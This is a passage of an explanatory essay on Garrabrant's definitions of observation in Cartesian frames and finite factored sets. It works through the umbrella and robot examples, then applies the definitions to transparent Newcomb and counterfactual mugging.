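Adding detail to the possible worlds can also mean that an agent no longer observes something. Suppose the person with the umbrella has to open the curtains to follow either conditional option, but leaves them shut when following plain "take" or "leave". If the possible worlds record the curtains, "take only if it rains" doesn't give the same result as "take" on a rainy day, because the curtains are open in one case and shut in the other. The agent therefore doesn't observe rain in this model, although it does in a model that leaves out the curtains.

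This is awkward because looking at things usually leaves some trace. It matters less for the robots, whose sensors deliver an input whichever program is running. Likewise, if the person opens the curtains every morning, even when planning to take the umbrella regardless, they still count as observing the weather.

Noise is harder to deal with. Suppose a weather sensor is right 90% of the time, and the possible worlds record only the weather and whether the agent takes its umbrella. The agent can take its umbrella exactly when the sensor reads "rain", but not exactly when it rains, so it observes only trivial events. Adding the sensor's reading to the possible worlds lets the agent observe the reading, but it also reintroduces the input that the definition was meant to avoid.

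### Observation in finite factored sets

Garrabrant (2021) offers a later framework in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* and writes that it captures a meaningful notion of time, whereas Cartesian frames mostly fail to.

A finite factored set is a finite set of possibilities together with some factors. Each factor sorts the possibilities into classes, and choosing one class from every factor leaves exactly one possibility. In the umbrella example, the factors could be the weather, what the agent would do if it rained, and what it would do if it were sunny. Each has two classes, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities.

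A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The history of whether the agent carries an umbrella contains all three factors, and the weather's history contains only the weather, so the weather comes before the carrying. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, and conditional orthogonality extends this to cases where some event is given. Garrabrant proves that two variables are conditionally orthogonal exactly when they are conditionally independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent.

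A choice observes an event, relative to the things the agent cares about, if it meets two conditions:

1. The choice is orthogonal to whether the event holds.
2. Given that the event doesn't hold, the choice is orthogonal to everything the agent cares about.

The agent can safely assume the event holds when making this choice, even if it doesn't, because the choice can't affect whether the event holds, and if the event doesn't hold, the choice makes no difference.

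The choice of what to do if it rains meets both conditions for the event "rain". The agent's whole policy doesn't, because it also determines what happens in the sun. A second definition applies to whole agents. An agent observes which of several cases holds if its choice is orthogonal to which case it is, and the choice can be split into parts, one for each case, so that each part affects nothing the agent cares about in the other cases. The agent with the full policy meets this definition, since its choice splits into what to do in rain and what to do in sun. An agent that can only take or leave the umbrella doesn't, because its one decision matters in both kinds of weather.

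This compares the two robots more finely than Cartesian frames did. Treat each entry in the robot's program as a separate factor. In the straight robot, the entry for L affects the action only if the light is on the left, so the choice of that entry observes "the light is on the left". In the crossed robot, the same entry observes "the light is on the right". As whole agents, both robots observe the same three cases, {ahead, behind}, {left} and {right}. The crossed wires change only which entry observes which case, and the difference is visible only if the modeller keeps track of which entry is which.

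### Seeing something without observing it

Garrabrant applies the two conditions to a pair of thought experiments about agents whose behaviour someone else can predict.

In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers a player two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Normally the second box is closed, but in Gary Drescher's transparent version, the player can see into both. Suppose the predictor fills the second box exactly when it expects that the player would take only that box on seeing it full.

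A player looking at a million dollars doesn't count as observing it, because the choice of what to do on seeing a full box determines whether the box is full. This violates the first condition. A player who reasons "the money is there, so I may as well take both boxes" relies on an assumption that this policy makes false. In Cartesian frames, the player also can't observe the contents of the box, because the player affects them.

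Vladimir Nesov's 2009 thought experiment *Counterfactual Mugging* violates the second condition instead. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails, so it is too late to sign a contract that would force it to pay.

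Here the agent's choice doesn't affect the coin, so the first condition holds. But if the coin lands heads, whether the agent gets $10,000 depends on what it would have done after tails.

| Choice | Event | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| what to do if it rains | rain | met | met |
| whether to take an umbrella, whatever the weather | rain | met | violated |
| what to do on seeing a full box | the box is full | violated | met |
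| whether to pay after tails | tails | met | violated |

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying only costs money. People disagree about whether an agent should pay, and the definition doesn't settle it, because the second condition depends on what the agent cares about. If the agent cares only about whether it loses $100, what it would do after tails doesn't matter when the coin lands heads, so it does observe tails. It doesn't observe tails if it also cares about the $10,000 it would have had. Someone who thinks the agent should keep its $100 could accept Garrabrant's definition but object to counting money the agent would have received only if the coin had landed heads.

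Exact orthogonality is hard for a physical agent to satisfy, because its choices have small effects on many things. Garrabrant suggests that an agent might treat it as a simplifying assumption. On seeing a coin land heads, the agent would assume that its decision has no effect on the worlds where the coin landed tails, even though this may be only approximately true. That seems sensible for ordinary coins, but the two thought experiments show where it would go wrong.

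A related problem is that an agent's prediction of the outcome of its decision can itself work like an input. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, introduces this with a game of chess. My guess about your reply influences my move, which influences your reply, so your reply seems to come both before and after my decision. Garrabrant proposes treating the guess as a coarser version of the actual outcome, so that the coarse version can come before the decision and the full outcome after it. He presents this as speculation, along with most of the other applications to embedded agents.

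Like Cartesian frames, factored sets have no dedicated part for internal state. A robot's memory would be another variable that the modeller has to pick out. Garrabrant notes that describing a set of possible worlds with two factors amounts to giving a Cartesian frame without saying which factor is the agent and which is the environment, so the modeller has to specify that too.
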